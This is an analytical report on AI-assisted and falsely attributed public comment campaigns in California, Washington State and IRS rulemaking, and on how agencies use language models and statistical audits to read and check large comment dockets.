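Five replies are far too few to establish what share of the emails were falsely attributed. Three of the five were denials, or 60 percent, but the standard exact method gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 15 to 95 percent, or about 3,000 to 19,000 of the 20,000 emails. Any share in that range fits the replies reasonably well. If the true share were 15 percent, a random sample of five would include three or more falsely attributed emails only about one time in forty, and if it were 95 percent, three or fewer would be about equally rare.

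Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because it treats the five people who replied as a random sample of all the senders, when they chose to reply and 167 others did not. People who discover that a stranger has used their name have more reason to answer than people who clicked "send" and forgot about it. If people whose names had been misused were five times as likely to reply, three denials in five would point to a true share of about 23 percent. The bias could also run the other way. If half of the misused names came with dead email addresses, and everyone else was equally likely to reply, the same five answers would point to 75 percent.

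It is possible to set limits without guessing who tends to reply:

lowest possible share = denials ÷ people contacted

highest possible share = (people contacted − confirmations) ÷ people contacted

The lowest figure is correct if everyone who did not reply had agreed to their email, and the highest is correct if none of them had. For the district's check, the limits are 3 ÷ 172, or about 2 percent, and 170 ÷ 172, or about 99 percent. The gap between the limits always equals the share of people who did not reply.

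The next table shows what the district could have concluded if more of the 172 people had answered and 60 percent of those who answered had still denied sending anything.

| Replies from 172 people | Denials | 95% interval if those who replied are typical | Possible share among the 172, whoever replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 15–95% | 2–99% |
| 50 | 30 | 45–74% | 17–88% |
| 120 | 72 | 51–69% | 42–72% |
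| 155 | 93 | 52–68% | 54–64% |

With 120 replies, a response rate of 70 percent, the district could have said that at least four in ten of the people it contacted had not knowingly sent an email, and with 155 replies, that most had not. It could extend either finding to all 20,000 emails only if it had picked the 172 people at random, and it should then allow roughly another seven or eight percentage points in each direction for chance.

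Following up with a few hundred randomly chosen people by phone or in person would tell the district far more than another mass email. Pollsters often aim for about 385 replies, which gives a margin of error of five percentage points when the sample is random. At its response rate of 2.9 percent, the district would have to contact about 13,200 people to get that many replies, and 97 percent of them would still not reply. Nastri told the board in March 2026 that the district was considering a "more aggressive" check and a secure portal for comments.

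A public website, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, lets people search the names on the emails and invites those who did not comment to report it. These reports can uncover more individual cases and perhaps witnesses for an investigation, but they can't show how common such cases are, because people who remember sending their email have no reason to report anything.

### Whether the emails changed the vote

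The vote was 7-5, so the emails could have decided it by changing two members' votes. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink said they had made "a massive difference in turning the tide", but he was promoting a campaign he had run, in a sponsored article.

The board was also under other pressure. Klink told the newspaper that nearly 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. About 250 people joined the meeting to speak for or against them, and many opponents were worried about costs. In the weeks before the vote, a federal prosecutor had warned the board that his office would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Two years earlier, a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings.

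Neither the Los Angeles Times nor Takemura quotes a board member who changed sides because of the emails. The emails could plausibly have helped, particularly since the board's elected and appointed members may care about local opinion in a way that federal rule-writers are not supposed to. But with so many other pressures acting at once, we can infer very little from the 7-5 margin about how much the emails contributed. Interviews with the members might reveal more, if they were willing to be candid.

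In February 2026, advocates asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate (CleanTechnica, *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate*, 2026). State lawmakers made a similar request to the attorney general the following month (CleanTechnica, *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, 2026). Takemura found that neither office had opened a formal investigation by then. The board had sent the rules back to a committee after the vote, with no date for reconsidering them.

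### The Bay Area

A smaller campaign near San Francisco produced firmer evidence of false attribution. The Bay Area Air District was considering how to carry out a rule to phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. Its board members received emails asking for more study of the economic effects of the district's regulations. The emails came through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI, on behalf of a coalition organized by the Bay Area Council, a business association.

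A watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails through a records request. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 were sent without the consent of the people named, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026). That is at least about 12 percent, compared with 2 percent of the people the South Coast district contacted. One of the ten, Anthony Clewis, called his email forged. As in Southern California, it is unclear whether AI wrote any of the text. The Sierra Club and its allies asked the attorney general and three district attorneys to investigate.

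In the spring of 2026, the district's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. In *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, Green (2026) found lobbying disclosures showing that Chevron had given the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Council was campaigning against the rule at the time but did not say what the money was for. The Chronicle had reported on the emails in March, before that quarter began, so the disclosures don't show that Chevron paid for them.

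A later California law, SB 1159, enacted on September 30, 2026, excludes AI systems from the definition of a "person" in several statutes on public access and participation, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). It would probably have made little difference in either Californian case, because the emails carried people's names and the companies that sent them were working for human clients.

### Washington State's income tax

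In February 2026, Washington State legislators were considering SB 6346, a 9.9 percent tax on annual income above $1 million. Anyone can register support for or opposition to a bill on the legislature's website before a hearing. Some of the people registered as opponents of this bill actually supported it, including union leaders and State Senator Victoria Hunt, a co-sponsor, whose name appeared twice. GeekWire's *Group alleges fake sign-ins used to pad apparent opposition* reported that Invest in Washington Now, a group campaigning for the tax, had confirmed more than 100 false entries.

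The group also counted 37,824 duplicate names across two hearings, but acknowledged that some might belong to different people with common names. After nearly 200 people complained, House staff ran their own search of the list for duplicates, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill*. Their first review found more than 19,000, the Everett Post reported. The House finance chair, April Berg, later referred to potentially tens of thousands of fraudulent or duplicate entries. She said in Washington State House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire's Tax* (2026) that the Chief Clerk's Office was investigating and that the House had informed the state attorney general.

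*Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* (Wilson, 2026) described the campaign as apparently the first driven by an AI-backed system. But the disputed entries were names on a for-or-against list, so no one needed an LLM to write letters. Weiss had recommended that federal comment sites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to stop bots, and this page already had one. *The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* (Unmitigated Risk, 2026), a blog post skeptical of the allegations, notes that commercial services use paid workers to solve such puzzles and complete forms, at a price of $1 to $3 per thousand submissions. At the higher price, 38,000 false entries would cost about $114.

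The same post analyzes 123,289 entries and finds suspicious patterns on both sides. It treats names that appeared only overnight as suspect, which is a doubtful test, since most people sign in once and some do it late at night. After removing those names and counting each remaining name once, it finds about 90,400 names against the tax and 9,100 in favor. For fraud to account for the whole margin, about nine in ten of the names against the tax would have to be false. The public list isn't enough to rule that out, because it includes no IP addresses and nobody checked identities when people signed in. If the legislature kept its server logs, investigators could at least see how many entries came from the same few connections.

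## The tax agency's 44,000 comments on digital assets

In August 2023, the Treasury Department and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) proposed that brokers report their customers' sales of digital assets, such as cryptocurrency, to the government. The proposal has 44,821 comments on regulations.gov. Their December 2023 proposal on a tax credit for producing clean hydrogen has 29,989. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined both dockets in its July 2026 audit of tax rulemaking. The main difficulty was reading all these comments, whereas the dispute in California and Washington State was about who had sent the comments there.

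### Templates and individually worded letters

IRS officials told GAO that interest groups had encouraged comments on the hydrogen rule by giving their members templates. Some commenters on digital assets said they had used AI to write their comments. The officials said AI increased both the number of comments and the work of handling them. Other commenters complained that AI-written submissions had "spammed" the agency and would make their own concerns harder to hear.

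A reviewer who has read one copy of a template letter can skim the rest for anything the senders added, but has to read an individually worded letter to the end even if it repeats the point of the last one. Suppose that nine in ten hydrogen comments were copies and that every digital asset comment was worded differently. At four minutes per text, the hydrogen docket would take about 200 hours to read after software removed the copies, and the digital asset docket would take about 3,000. That is 15 times as long for a docket with one and a half times as many comments.

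GAO found that software had helped the IRS identify duplicates among the digital asset comments too, so some of them must have been form letters. The number of comments written by AI is unknown.

Many of the digital asset comments made the same requests and objections. National Law Review's *It's Raining Crypto Bots* listed five common themes. Commenters wanted the rule to exclude stablecoins (tokens designed to hold a steady value) and non-fungible tokens (unique digital items). They objected to reporting transaction IDs and wallet addresses, and to the broad definition of "broker". They also raised privacy and data security concerns, and asked for a later start date. The agency could answer each of these points once. Most of the work was checking the other letters for further points that needed an answer.

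Officials heard spoken objections in much less time. Thirteen speakers presented their concerns in a 90-minute telephone hearing, according to The Tax Adviser's *Proposed crypto regs define broker broadly, industry says*.

It is also unclear how many comments the agency received. Regulations.gov gives a second, much larger total for the digital asset docket, 125,070, which National Law Review and The Tax Adviser both treat as the number of comments. GAO cautions that the larger total may include attachments. But the equivalent totals for the hydrogen docket differ by only 78, and commenters are unlikely to have attached about 80,000 files in one docket and almost none in the other. The IRS may have received about 80,000 letters that it did not post individually. Identical copies would have added little reading, but if each letter was worded differently, the whole docket would have taken about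 8,300 hours to read.

### How near-duplicate detection works

A common way to find near-duplicates is to compare short sequences of words. The software ignores capitals and punctuation and splits each text into every run of, say, three consecutive words. The runs overlap, so a 20-word sentence contains 18 of them. The software then measures how much two texts have in common:

similarity = sequences found in both texts ÷ sequences found in either text

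Programs group together texts whose similarity exceeds a chosen threshold. A docket of 44,821 comments contains about a billion possible pairs, so the programs use shortcuts to avoid comparing them all.

Suppose someone submits this comment:

"The proposed definition of broker is too broad and would force software developers to collect data they do not have."

A second person sends the same sentence but writes "far too broad". A third asks an LLM to put the point in different words and gets this:

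"Because the rule defines brokers so broadly, people who write software would have to report customer information they do not have."

| Version | Words | Three-word sequences | Shared with the original | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 18 | 18 | 100% |
| Copy with "far" added | 21 | 19 | 16 | 76% |
| AI paraphrase | 21 | 19 | 2 | 6% |

Adding "far" breaks two of the original sequences and creates three new ones, so the two versions share 16 of 21 sequences. The paraphrase shares only "they do not" and "do not have", or 2 of 35. With a threshold of 50 percent, the software groups the first two comments and leaves the paraphrase for someone to read separately.

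Lowering the threshold far enough to catch the paraphrase would make the groups useless, because any comment of about the same length that included the words "they do not have" would also score around 6 percent, even if it was about hydrogen. Catching the paraphrase reliably takes software that compares meaning, such as an LLM.

The method can also group texts that a reviewer should read separately. If someone adds an original 25-word sentence to the end of a 300-word form letter, the result is still 92 percent similar to the template. The added sentence could be a significant comment that needs an answer, and a reviewer who opens only one letter from the group would probably miss it. Missing it would put the agency at greater legal risk than missing a thousand paraphrases of a point it has already answered. Software can make this less likely by highlighting the differences within a group,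 if staff look at them.

### What the IRS had to work with

The IRS uses litigation-support software to find duplicate comments on proposed rules that it expects someone to challenge in court. On the digital asset rule, the software also helped staff categorize comments, for example by how responsive each one was to the proposal. But officials told GAO that they had used it on only about five proposed rules. Even when they expected a lawsuit, they sometimes considered the software less efficient than manual review, because staff first had to upload the comments and set up accounts.

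That is a reasonable judgment for most tax rules, which attract few comments. If the software took 20 hours to set up and saved four minutes per duplicate, it would save time overall only after removing more than 300 duplicates. The hydrogen docket probably had far more than that.

The software has no AI features, according to the contract GAO reviewed, and the IRS's January 2026 inventory of AI systems included none for analyzing comments on tax regulations. Officials in the Office of Chief Counsel, the IRS legal department that drafts tax regulations with Treasury, said that other IRS offices had discussed developing such tools. The officials said they would need to assess whether AI analysis of comments met the APA's requirements. GAO itself used an LLM for a smaller task in the same audit, summarizing public suggestions for which tax rules to write next. The IRS receives 51 to 105 comments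 a year on that subject.

The IRS also had no policy on mass comments or AI-written ones. Its handbook for writing regulations mentions neither, and officials had no formal definition of a mass comment campaign. They told GAO in January 2026 that they had no way to identify comments written with AI. This last gap probably matters less than the lack of a better grouping tool. The officials accept that they must consider every unique comment whether or not AI wrote it, so a reliable detector would not reduce their reading.

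### The prediction of slower rulemaking

When ChatGPT was new, Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* predicted much of this. The essay argued that AI would let mass campaigns express the same idea in many different ways. This would strain the software that agencies use to group similar comments, so agencies would have to spend more on analysis, and rulemaking could become even slower. The essay also noted that the tactic might appeal to advocates who wanted to obstruct a rule.

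They were less worried about someone overwhelming regulations.gov itself, partly because the site limits automated submissions to 500 an hour, though a sender could still file 44,821 comments in less than four days at that rate. They did see a problem with large numbers of authentic, substantive and varied comments, which would not break the site's rules but could greatly increase an agency's workload.

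The first part of the prediction held up well, since GAO found that AI makes near-duplicate comments harder to identify.

But the comments do not seem to have delayed the digital asset and hydrogen rules. Treasury and IRS officials told GAO that the number of comments had not substantially altered their timetable for either rule, and that they had enough staff at the time to address the comments and finish both. Bloomberg Tax's *Proposed Crypto Broker Rules Garner 13,000 Comments to IRS* (2023) reported, weeks before the comment period closed, that the IRS did not expect the volume to delay the final digital asset rules. The first part of the digital asset rule came out in July 2024, less than eleven months after the proposal, and the second part followed in December. The hydrogen rule took just over a year.

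A rough calculation makes the officials' account believable. About eight months passed between the end of the digital asset comment period and the first final rule. Five people working full time could have put in about 5,800 hours in that period. Reading all 44,821 posted comments, including duplicates, would have taken 3,000 hours, a load of about 0.5. That would have left them nearly half their time to analyze the arguments and write the rule, and skipping the duplicates that the software found would have left them more.

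Still, meeting a deadline doesn't show that staff read the comments carefully, and the officials were assessing their own work. Both rules also came out shortly before a new administration took office in January 2025, so officials had a strong reason to finish on time however many comments they received. A lawsuit could have tested whether they had missed anything in the second part of the digital asset rule, but Congress passed a resolution disapproving that part in March 2025, and the President signed the resolution in April.

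Even with those reservations, this case is evidence against the idea that a large, partly AI-written docket must slow an agency down. The Brookings prediction of extra work was correct, but the IRS was able to absorb that work.

### After the staff cuts

The officials said they had enough staff "at the time", but the IRS has since become much smaller. From January 2025 to January 2026, 31,273 employees left, about 30 percent of the workforce, according to the *Snapshot Report* (2026) by TIGTA, the Treasury inspector general who oversees the agency. After new hires, the workforce had shrunk by 28 percent, from about 103,000 employees to 74,000, as CFO Brew's *The IRS leaned on senior employees during critical staffing shortages* reported.

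The decline then largely stopped. By October 2026, the IRS had hired more than 4,000 people that year and its headcount was mostly unchanged, according to *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026). A month later, *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026) reported that staffing was in line with historical levels but that the agency had lost many experienced employees in the cuts.

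The agency-wide figures overstate the loss among the people who write tax regulations. The IRS Office of Chief Counsel, where they work, had 2,740 employees in January 2025. In June, the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent official within the IRS, projected that departures would reduce that number by 13 percent, to 2,387, as reported in TheTaxBook's *National Taxpayer Advocate Issues Mid-Year Report to Congress*. The office has since resumed hiring, according to one of its job advertisements.

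The digital asset docket would have stayed manageable after a 13 percent cut in the hypothetical five-person team's hours. The team's load would have risen from about 0.5 to 0.6, and it would have taken about 76,000 distinct comments to fill its reduced hours. Comments could easily reach that number, because an organizer with an LLM can double the size of a campaign for very little money. The cuts have reduced the agency's margin, but growth in individually worded comments is a bigger threat to it.

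Losing experienced people may do more harm than the headcount suggests. Almost anyone can recognize a complaint that the definition of "broker" is too broad, but it may take a specialist to notice that a comment has exposed a flaw in the rule. Bloomberg Tax's *Brain Drain at IRS Chief Counsel to Stymie GOP Tax Law Rollout* (2025) found that managers had left eight of the 17 divisions in the IRS chief counsel's office that year. Scott Vance, a former associate chief counsel, warned that new hires would need time to get up to speed. Mark Schneider, who had left a similar post that month, was more optimistic and expected the office to finish its most important work, with divisions lending attorneys to major projects.

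If Schneider is right, a rule with a huge docket may still come out on time because the agency delays other rules. GAO's finding about timetables would not capture those delays, since it covers only the digital asset and hydrogen rules. As of February 2026, Treasury and the IRS planned to propose 30 more regulations to carry out the 2025 tax law, and work on those could be delayed.

The cuts have also made it harder for the IRS to build a better tool for reading comments. FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says* described a separate GAO audit of the agency's AI work. The research division, one of the agency's most active AI users, had lost 63 people who worked on AI full or part time. Another AI team lost half its staff, and the agency paused or suspended support for 10 of that team's 11 projects. Buying a commercial tool would avoid some of this difficulty,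 but the procurement office had also lost more than 40 percent of its staff.

### GAO's advice and Treasury's answer

GAO recommended that the IRS set policies and procedures for efficiently identifying, documenting and handling mass comments, including those written with AI. Treasury disagreed, saying that its existing guidelines reflect extensive experience with mass comments and deliberately do not prescribe how staff should handle them, though it acknowledged that AI is developing rapidly. GAO responded that the IRS manual has no specific guidance on mass comments and that staff seldom use the software they have.

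The recommendation was still open when GAO published its report in July 2026. GAO had addressed it to the Commissioner of Internal Revenue, a post vacant since March, according to Brookings' *Leadership and workforce*.

Treasury is right that a single procedure would not suit every docket, since some tax proposals receive no comments. But the officials' main complaint about their software was the setup time, and a simple policy could help with that. For example, staff could prepare the accounts before a controversial proposal comes out and upload comments once a few hundred have arrived. This would have suited the hydrogen docket, where many people used the same templates. It would help much less with comments reworded by AI, because the software would still fail to group them.

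## Using language models to read comments in bulk

The IRS's software can match comments only if they share wording. An LLM can also match comments that make the same point in different words. A docket of 100,000 comments of 200 words each contains about 27 million tokens, so at the $15 per million assumed earlier, having an LLM read it once costs about $400. Human reviewers would need about 6,700 hours to read it. Agencies could cancel out much of the sender's advantage this way, as long as the model finds the points the agencies have to answer.

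### How the pipeline works

Models tend to lose detail when they have to digest thousands of comments at once, so developers usually split the work into steps.

The software first turns every submission, including scanned attachments, into clean text and removes near-duplicates. Material can be lost at this stage. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments from 44 federal agencies but got usable text from only about 71 percent, because some records were unreachable and some PDFs were unreadable. An agency should do better because it holds the original files. Still, if a trade association's scanned filing comes out as gibberish, its arguments drop out of the review without anyone having decided to ignore them.

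A model then reads each remaining text and lists the separate claims in it. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a convenience store worker's comment on a 2016 Agriculture Department proposal about what stores must stock to accept SNAP benefits, the federal aid that helps people with low incomes buy food. The worker made two claims, which a good extraction would list separately: the store also had to serve customers who don't use SNAP, and having to display a fixed number of units at all times would make perishable food spoil.

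Next, the software groups claims by meaning. It converts each claim into a long list of numbers, so that claims with similar meanings get similar lists, and puts those claims together. The worker's point about spoiled food would join other comments about waste, even if they used different words. The software also links each group to the provision it concerns, here the minimum number of units, so that the official responsible for that provision sees it. Finally, a model summarizes each group, and a person checks the summaries against the original comments and decides which points need an answer.

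Errors accumulate from step to step. If four steps each preserve 97 percent of the significant comments, only about 89 percent reach the person at the end. In a docket with 50 significant comments, that person would never see about six of them, and the summaries would not show that any were missing.

### Agencies that use such tools

At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyze comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. That is a small part of the government's use of AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites an official inventory of 3,611 uses.

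The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. The Transportation Department uses AI agents to categorize comments and detect their sentiment. Both examples come from Bloomberg reporting excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services made human review central to its pilot on a 2024 proposal about Head Start, the preschool program.

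The CDC's tool sorts comments into support, opposition or neither, a task called stance classification. This is the easiest part of the job to automate and score, but it has little legal value, because agencies must answer arguments and don't have to count votes. Thematic coding, which sorts comments by the arguments they make, is closer to what courts expect. It is also much harder to test, as the British government's experience shows.

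### Consult

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI, an in-house development team, built a tool called Consult to analyze them. A model reads all the answers to a question and proposes a list of themes, which officials edit. The model then assigns one or more themes to each answer, and officials can correct its choices.

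The evaluations score Consult with a measure called F1, which combines two proportions:

precision = correct themes assigned ÷ all themes assigned

recall = correct themes assigned ÷ all themes that belong there

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a reviewer thinks an answer mentions both cost and privacy, and the tool assigns only cost. Precision is 100 percent, recall is 50 percent and F1 is 0.67 out of a possible 1.

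The first live test used a Scottish consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reported an F1 score of 0.76. Reviewers left the tool's themes unchanged for 60 percent of answers, and the median check took 23 seconds.

The tool was bad at recognizing arguments that were missing from its list of themes. It used the label "Other", meant for answers that fit no theme, 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. Some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes, and some were for negative answers that gave no clear reason, but others were for arguments that the list lacked. The reviewers later noticed that the model had included most of the missing themes in a longer list, which the software condensed before officials settled on the final version.

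The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a later, much larger test, in which 125 people checked 87,738 answers to a consultation about disability benefits. In the first stage, two reviewers checked each answer separately and were in exact agreement 65 percent of the time, with an F1 of 0.710. In the second, one reviewer checked each answer and left Consult's themes unchanged 73 percent of the time, with an F1 of 0.816. The evaluation concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

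The two scores are not quite comparable. They come from different sets of answers, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes between the stages. The first score measures how closely two people's corrections match, while the second measures how closely the tool's output matches one person's corrections of it. If that reviewer changes nothing, the tool gets a perfect score, even if the reviewer was tired and missed errors.

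Consult's evaluators mainly wanted to know whether the tool ranked the common themes correctly, and it did. On average, themes moved half a place in the ranking after human correction. US agencies need something different, because a single comment can raise the point that decides a lawsuit. In the second stage of the disability consultation, reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5 percent of the 70,738 answers, meaning that the answer made a substantive point not on the list of themes. The evaluators found this reassuring, since it suggested that the list covered the common themes. But that is about 3,200 answers, and a US agency looking for significant comments should probably start with those.

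### Reviewers who see the machine's answer first

In both tests of Consult, reviewers saw the tool's themes before choosing their own. People tend to stay close to a suggested answer (anchoring), so these tests may overstate the tool's accuracy.

The best evidence on this comes from a similar tool that the UK's Department for Transport developed with the Alan Turing Institute, a national research center for AI. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) compares the tool's work with that of people who analyzed answers without seeing its output and people who corrected its output. The tool's assignments of themes to answers scored an F1 of 0.75 in the first comparison and 0.93 in the second. The tool also found 75 percent of the themes that people had identified independently, and 90 percent of those on lists that people had made by editing its own.

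The gap may have causes other than anchoring. The two kinds of test used different sets of questions, the developers upgraded the models along the way, and the people correcting the output knew the policy area well. A cleaner experiment would give the same answers to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers and hide the machine's themes from one of them.

On a batch of campaign responses, Consult's F1 against human reviewers rose from only about 0.42 to 0.46 in the first stage to 0.86 in the second. The first-stage reviewers scored about 0.48 against each other. Reviewers could see Consult's themes in both stages, so anchoring alone can't explain the increase. Clearer themes might have helped, or the second group of reviewers might have been less inclined to make changes. The Incubator for AI treats the higher score as encouraging, but I would want an independent check before relying on it.

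The Transport tool also looks for "golden insights", rare points that could matter for policy. That is close to what a US agency needs. In live use, the tool's list included 90 percent of the rare points on the final list that officials approved. But officials made the final list by editing the tool's list and reading a random sample of responses. If five people in 100,000 raise a point, an official who reads 200 responses has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. The 90 percent figure is therefore almost no evidence of how many rare points the tool missed. The tests in which people worked independently covered only main themes.

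These tools save time. The Department for Transport estimates that its tool saves 50 to 70 percent of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation. Checking 100,000 answers at 19 seconds each, Consult's median in the disability test, would take about 530 hours. But the answers were short. The 200,000 processed by the Transport tool averaged about 40 words each. Nineteen seconds is enough for an official to confirm that a 40-word answer is about cost, but not to confirm that an engineering report contains nothing new.

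### Four models read the same docket

Najera and colleagues tested whether different models would organize the same comments the same way. They gave 1,260 comments on the SNAP stocking rule to four models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium. Each model recorded whether a comment supported or opposed the rule and named its main argument in one or two words. The researchers tried five versions of the instructions and labeled 150 comments themselves to measure accuracy.

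All four models classified stance well, with average accuracy between 92.7 and 95.6 percent. Rewording the instructions made little difference. But the models produced very different sets of arguments. GPT-5.4 produced 237 themes on average, and Mistral Medium 137. Only 18 of the 1,260 comments got the same theme from all four models, even after software had merged labels with similar meanings.

The researchers then gave the models 17 fixed categories, which nutrition experts had developed in an earlier study of the same docket. They ran each model ten times with these categories. The table compares each model's most frequent choice for each comment.

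| The four models' choices | Models named the themes | Models used expert categories |
|---|---|---|
| Same theme from all four | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Conflict over support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The fixed categories removed most of the deep disagreement among the models, but Najera and colleagues argue that they only hid it. Models choosing from so few categories will agree more often even if they understand the comments no better. The accuracy figures support this reading, since the models matched the researchers' own labels only 41 to 70 percent of the time.

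Mistral Medium was the most accurate model on support and opposition in the first test and the least accurate on themes in the second. An agency that chose its model by testing stance classification could have picked the worst of the four for finding arguments.

The models disagreed partly because the test allowed only one main argument per comment. For the convenience store worker's comment, one model gave "small store burden", another "inventory waste", and the other two "small business impact". All of these are reasonable, because the comment makes more than one point, but an official who sees only "small business impact" won't learn that the rule might cause food to spoil. A pipeline that lists every claim would avoid some of these conflicts. The researchers also acknowledge that they had no principled way to decide how similar two labels must be before the software merges them.

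In a further test, the four models and one person labeled 40 comments independently, then saw one another's labels and could revise their own. The person changed 21 labels. Twelve of the new labels matched something a model had already suggested, and nine were ideas that no model had offered in the first round. Seeing the models' work evidently influenced the person, sometimes for the better. In one case, a passage a model had quoted showed that the person's first label was too narrow. With one person and 40 comments, the test can't show how common such improvements are, but it suggests that people add something when they read the comments themselves instead of just approving a list.

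### Matching comments with agencies' answers

DOCKET, the dataset that Spangher and colleagues built, covers 2016 to 2026 and includes 22,400 final rules. To find out which comments each agency had answered, the researchers used language models to extract 13.6 million claims from the comments and about 94,000 responses from the final rules, and then matched the responses to the claims.

For each response, the software retrieved the 500 claims closest in meaning. A small model scored each pair. GPT-5 mini, a larger model, then made the final decision on pairs that scored above a low threshold. The small model's F1 on new pairs was 0.69, compared with 0.49 for the retrieval step alone.

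The average hides large differences between agencies. The small model scored between 0.73 and 0.81 for the top four, which included the Federal Aviation Administration and the Medicare agency. It scored below 0.1 for six others, including the Energy Department, the Justice Department and the Food and Drug Administration. Those six each had only one to 25 true matches in the test data, so their scores are very uncertain. With only one true match, a single miss gives a score of zero. Even so, an agency in that group would have no evidence that the method works on its dockets.

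The researchers also tested the whole system on the FCC's 2017 net neutrality docket, where the agency, unusually, had cited individual comments in its responses. An earlier study had recovered about 1,200 of these links between comments and responses, and the system found 88 percent of them. If it found significant comments at the same rate, it would miss six out of 50. Some of the links it missed were weak, such as passing references to a page of a company's filing. But the FCC had already noticed all the comments it cited, which may make them easier to find than the ones agencies overlook.

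The system linked about 18 percent of all comments to an agency response. This figure depends heavily on the FCC's dockets, which account for 30.6 million of the 42.3 million comments. When each group of near-duplicates is counted once, the share linked to a response ranges from 27 to 87 percent, depending on the agency. A missing link doesn't necessarily mean that an agency violated its duty to respond, because agencies don't have to answer insignificant comments and the software sometimes misses an answer that exists.

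In DOCKET, the median provision that drew any comments drew two. If a model misses one of them, the agency loses half the comments on that provision. About 30 percent of all comments in the dataset, and nearly one in ten of those from individuals, contained technical material such as citations to statutes. An agency therefore can't safely read only the comments from companies and law firms.

### When models write the comments

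In the same study, researchers asked models to suggest changes to proposed rules in 558 dockets and compared the suggestions with the comments people had submitted. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' claims matched one from a real commenter. The models' remarks covered 78 to 99 percent of a proposal's provisions, while people concentrated on 46 percent. Sixty percent of GPT-5 mini's claims were about procedure, compared with 16 percent of people's, and it hardly ever argued from experience. Most models agreed least with labor unions, even when the researchers told them to write from the point of view of particular groups.

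This result measures how well models predict comments, not how well they read them. It shows that an agency can't replace public comments with simulated ones, but not that a model misunderstands 70 to 82 percent of a docket. A claim that nobody else made may still be right, and if someone submits it, the agency may have to answer it. GPT-5 was the strongest model in the test, and newer models may predict comments better.

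Spangher and colleagues worry that models used to summarize comments would have the same bias, and would turn 100,000 varied comments into what a typical lawyer would have said. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. An agency could test it by checking whether summaries include points from unions and individuals as often as points from industry.

### What a clean audit shows

An agency that uses a model needs some way to check its work. The obvious method is to pick 300 comments at random, have someone read them and compare the results. If the reviewer finds no errors, the agency can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 1 percent. The calculation asks how high the error rate could be before a clean sample became unlikely:

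(1 − error rate)^300 = 0.05, so error rate ≈ 1%

A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of comments checked.

A one percent error rate allows for 1,000 errors in a docket of 100,000 comments, and those errors could include every comment that matters. Marcum and Paine warn that high totals can mask the few comments with information that would improve a rule. Suppose 50 of the 100,000 comments are significant. There is an 86 percent chance that a random sample of 300 will contain none of them, so the model could miss all 50 and still pass the audit.

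The next table shows how much random checking it takes to find a comment that a model missed, assuming the reviewer recognizes every missed comment in the sample.

| Missed comments among 100,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Hours at four minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 300 | 20 |
| 50 | 14% | 5,800 | 390 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 45,000 | 3,000 |
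| 1 | 0.3% | 95,000 | 6,300 |

If the model finds 45 of the 50 significant comments, the agency would have to read nearly half the docket at random to have a good chance of noticing that it missed any. A team of five can't read that much in three months. Random checks are useful for estimating how often the model mislabels ordinary comments, but they can't show that it catches the rare significant ones.

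### Better tests

An agency can measure how often a model misses points that need an answer by planting comments. Staff write, say, 60 comments that each contain a new point requiring an answer, and add them only to the copy of the docket that the model reads. They then count how many of the 60 points appear in the model's output. If all of them do, the agency can be 95 percent confident that the model misses fewer than about 5 percent of comments like these. If three are missing, the plausible range for the miss rate is about 1 to 14 percent.

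The planted comments should resemble real ones. If they are all short and clear, the test won't measure whether the model can find a sentence buried in a coalition's long filing, the kind of comment EPA mishandled in *Ohio*. Some should be in attachments, and some should be form letters with one original sentence added. Whoever wrote the model's instructions should not write the planted comments. Old dockets are another source of test material, particularly those in which a court later found that the agency had failed to answer a comment.

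Agencies can also run several models and have people read the comments on which they disagree, as Najera and colleagues recommend. How much time this saves depends on how the agency defines disagreement. Suppose a docket has 100,000 comments and the models disagree as often as they did on the SNAP docket. If the models name their own themes, they will assign three or four different themes to about 78,000 comments, which would take 5,200 hours to read. If they choose from fixed categories, that number falls to about 12,400 comments, or 830 hours of reading. Fixed categories make the method practical, but they can also hide a new argument that doesn't fit any of them.

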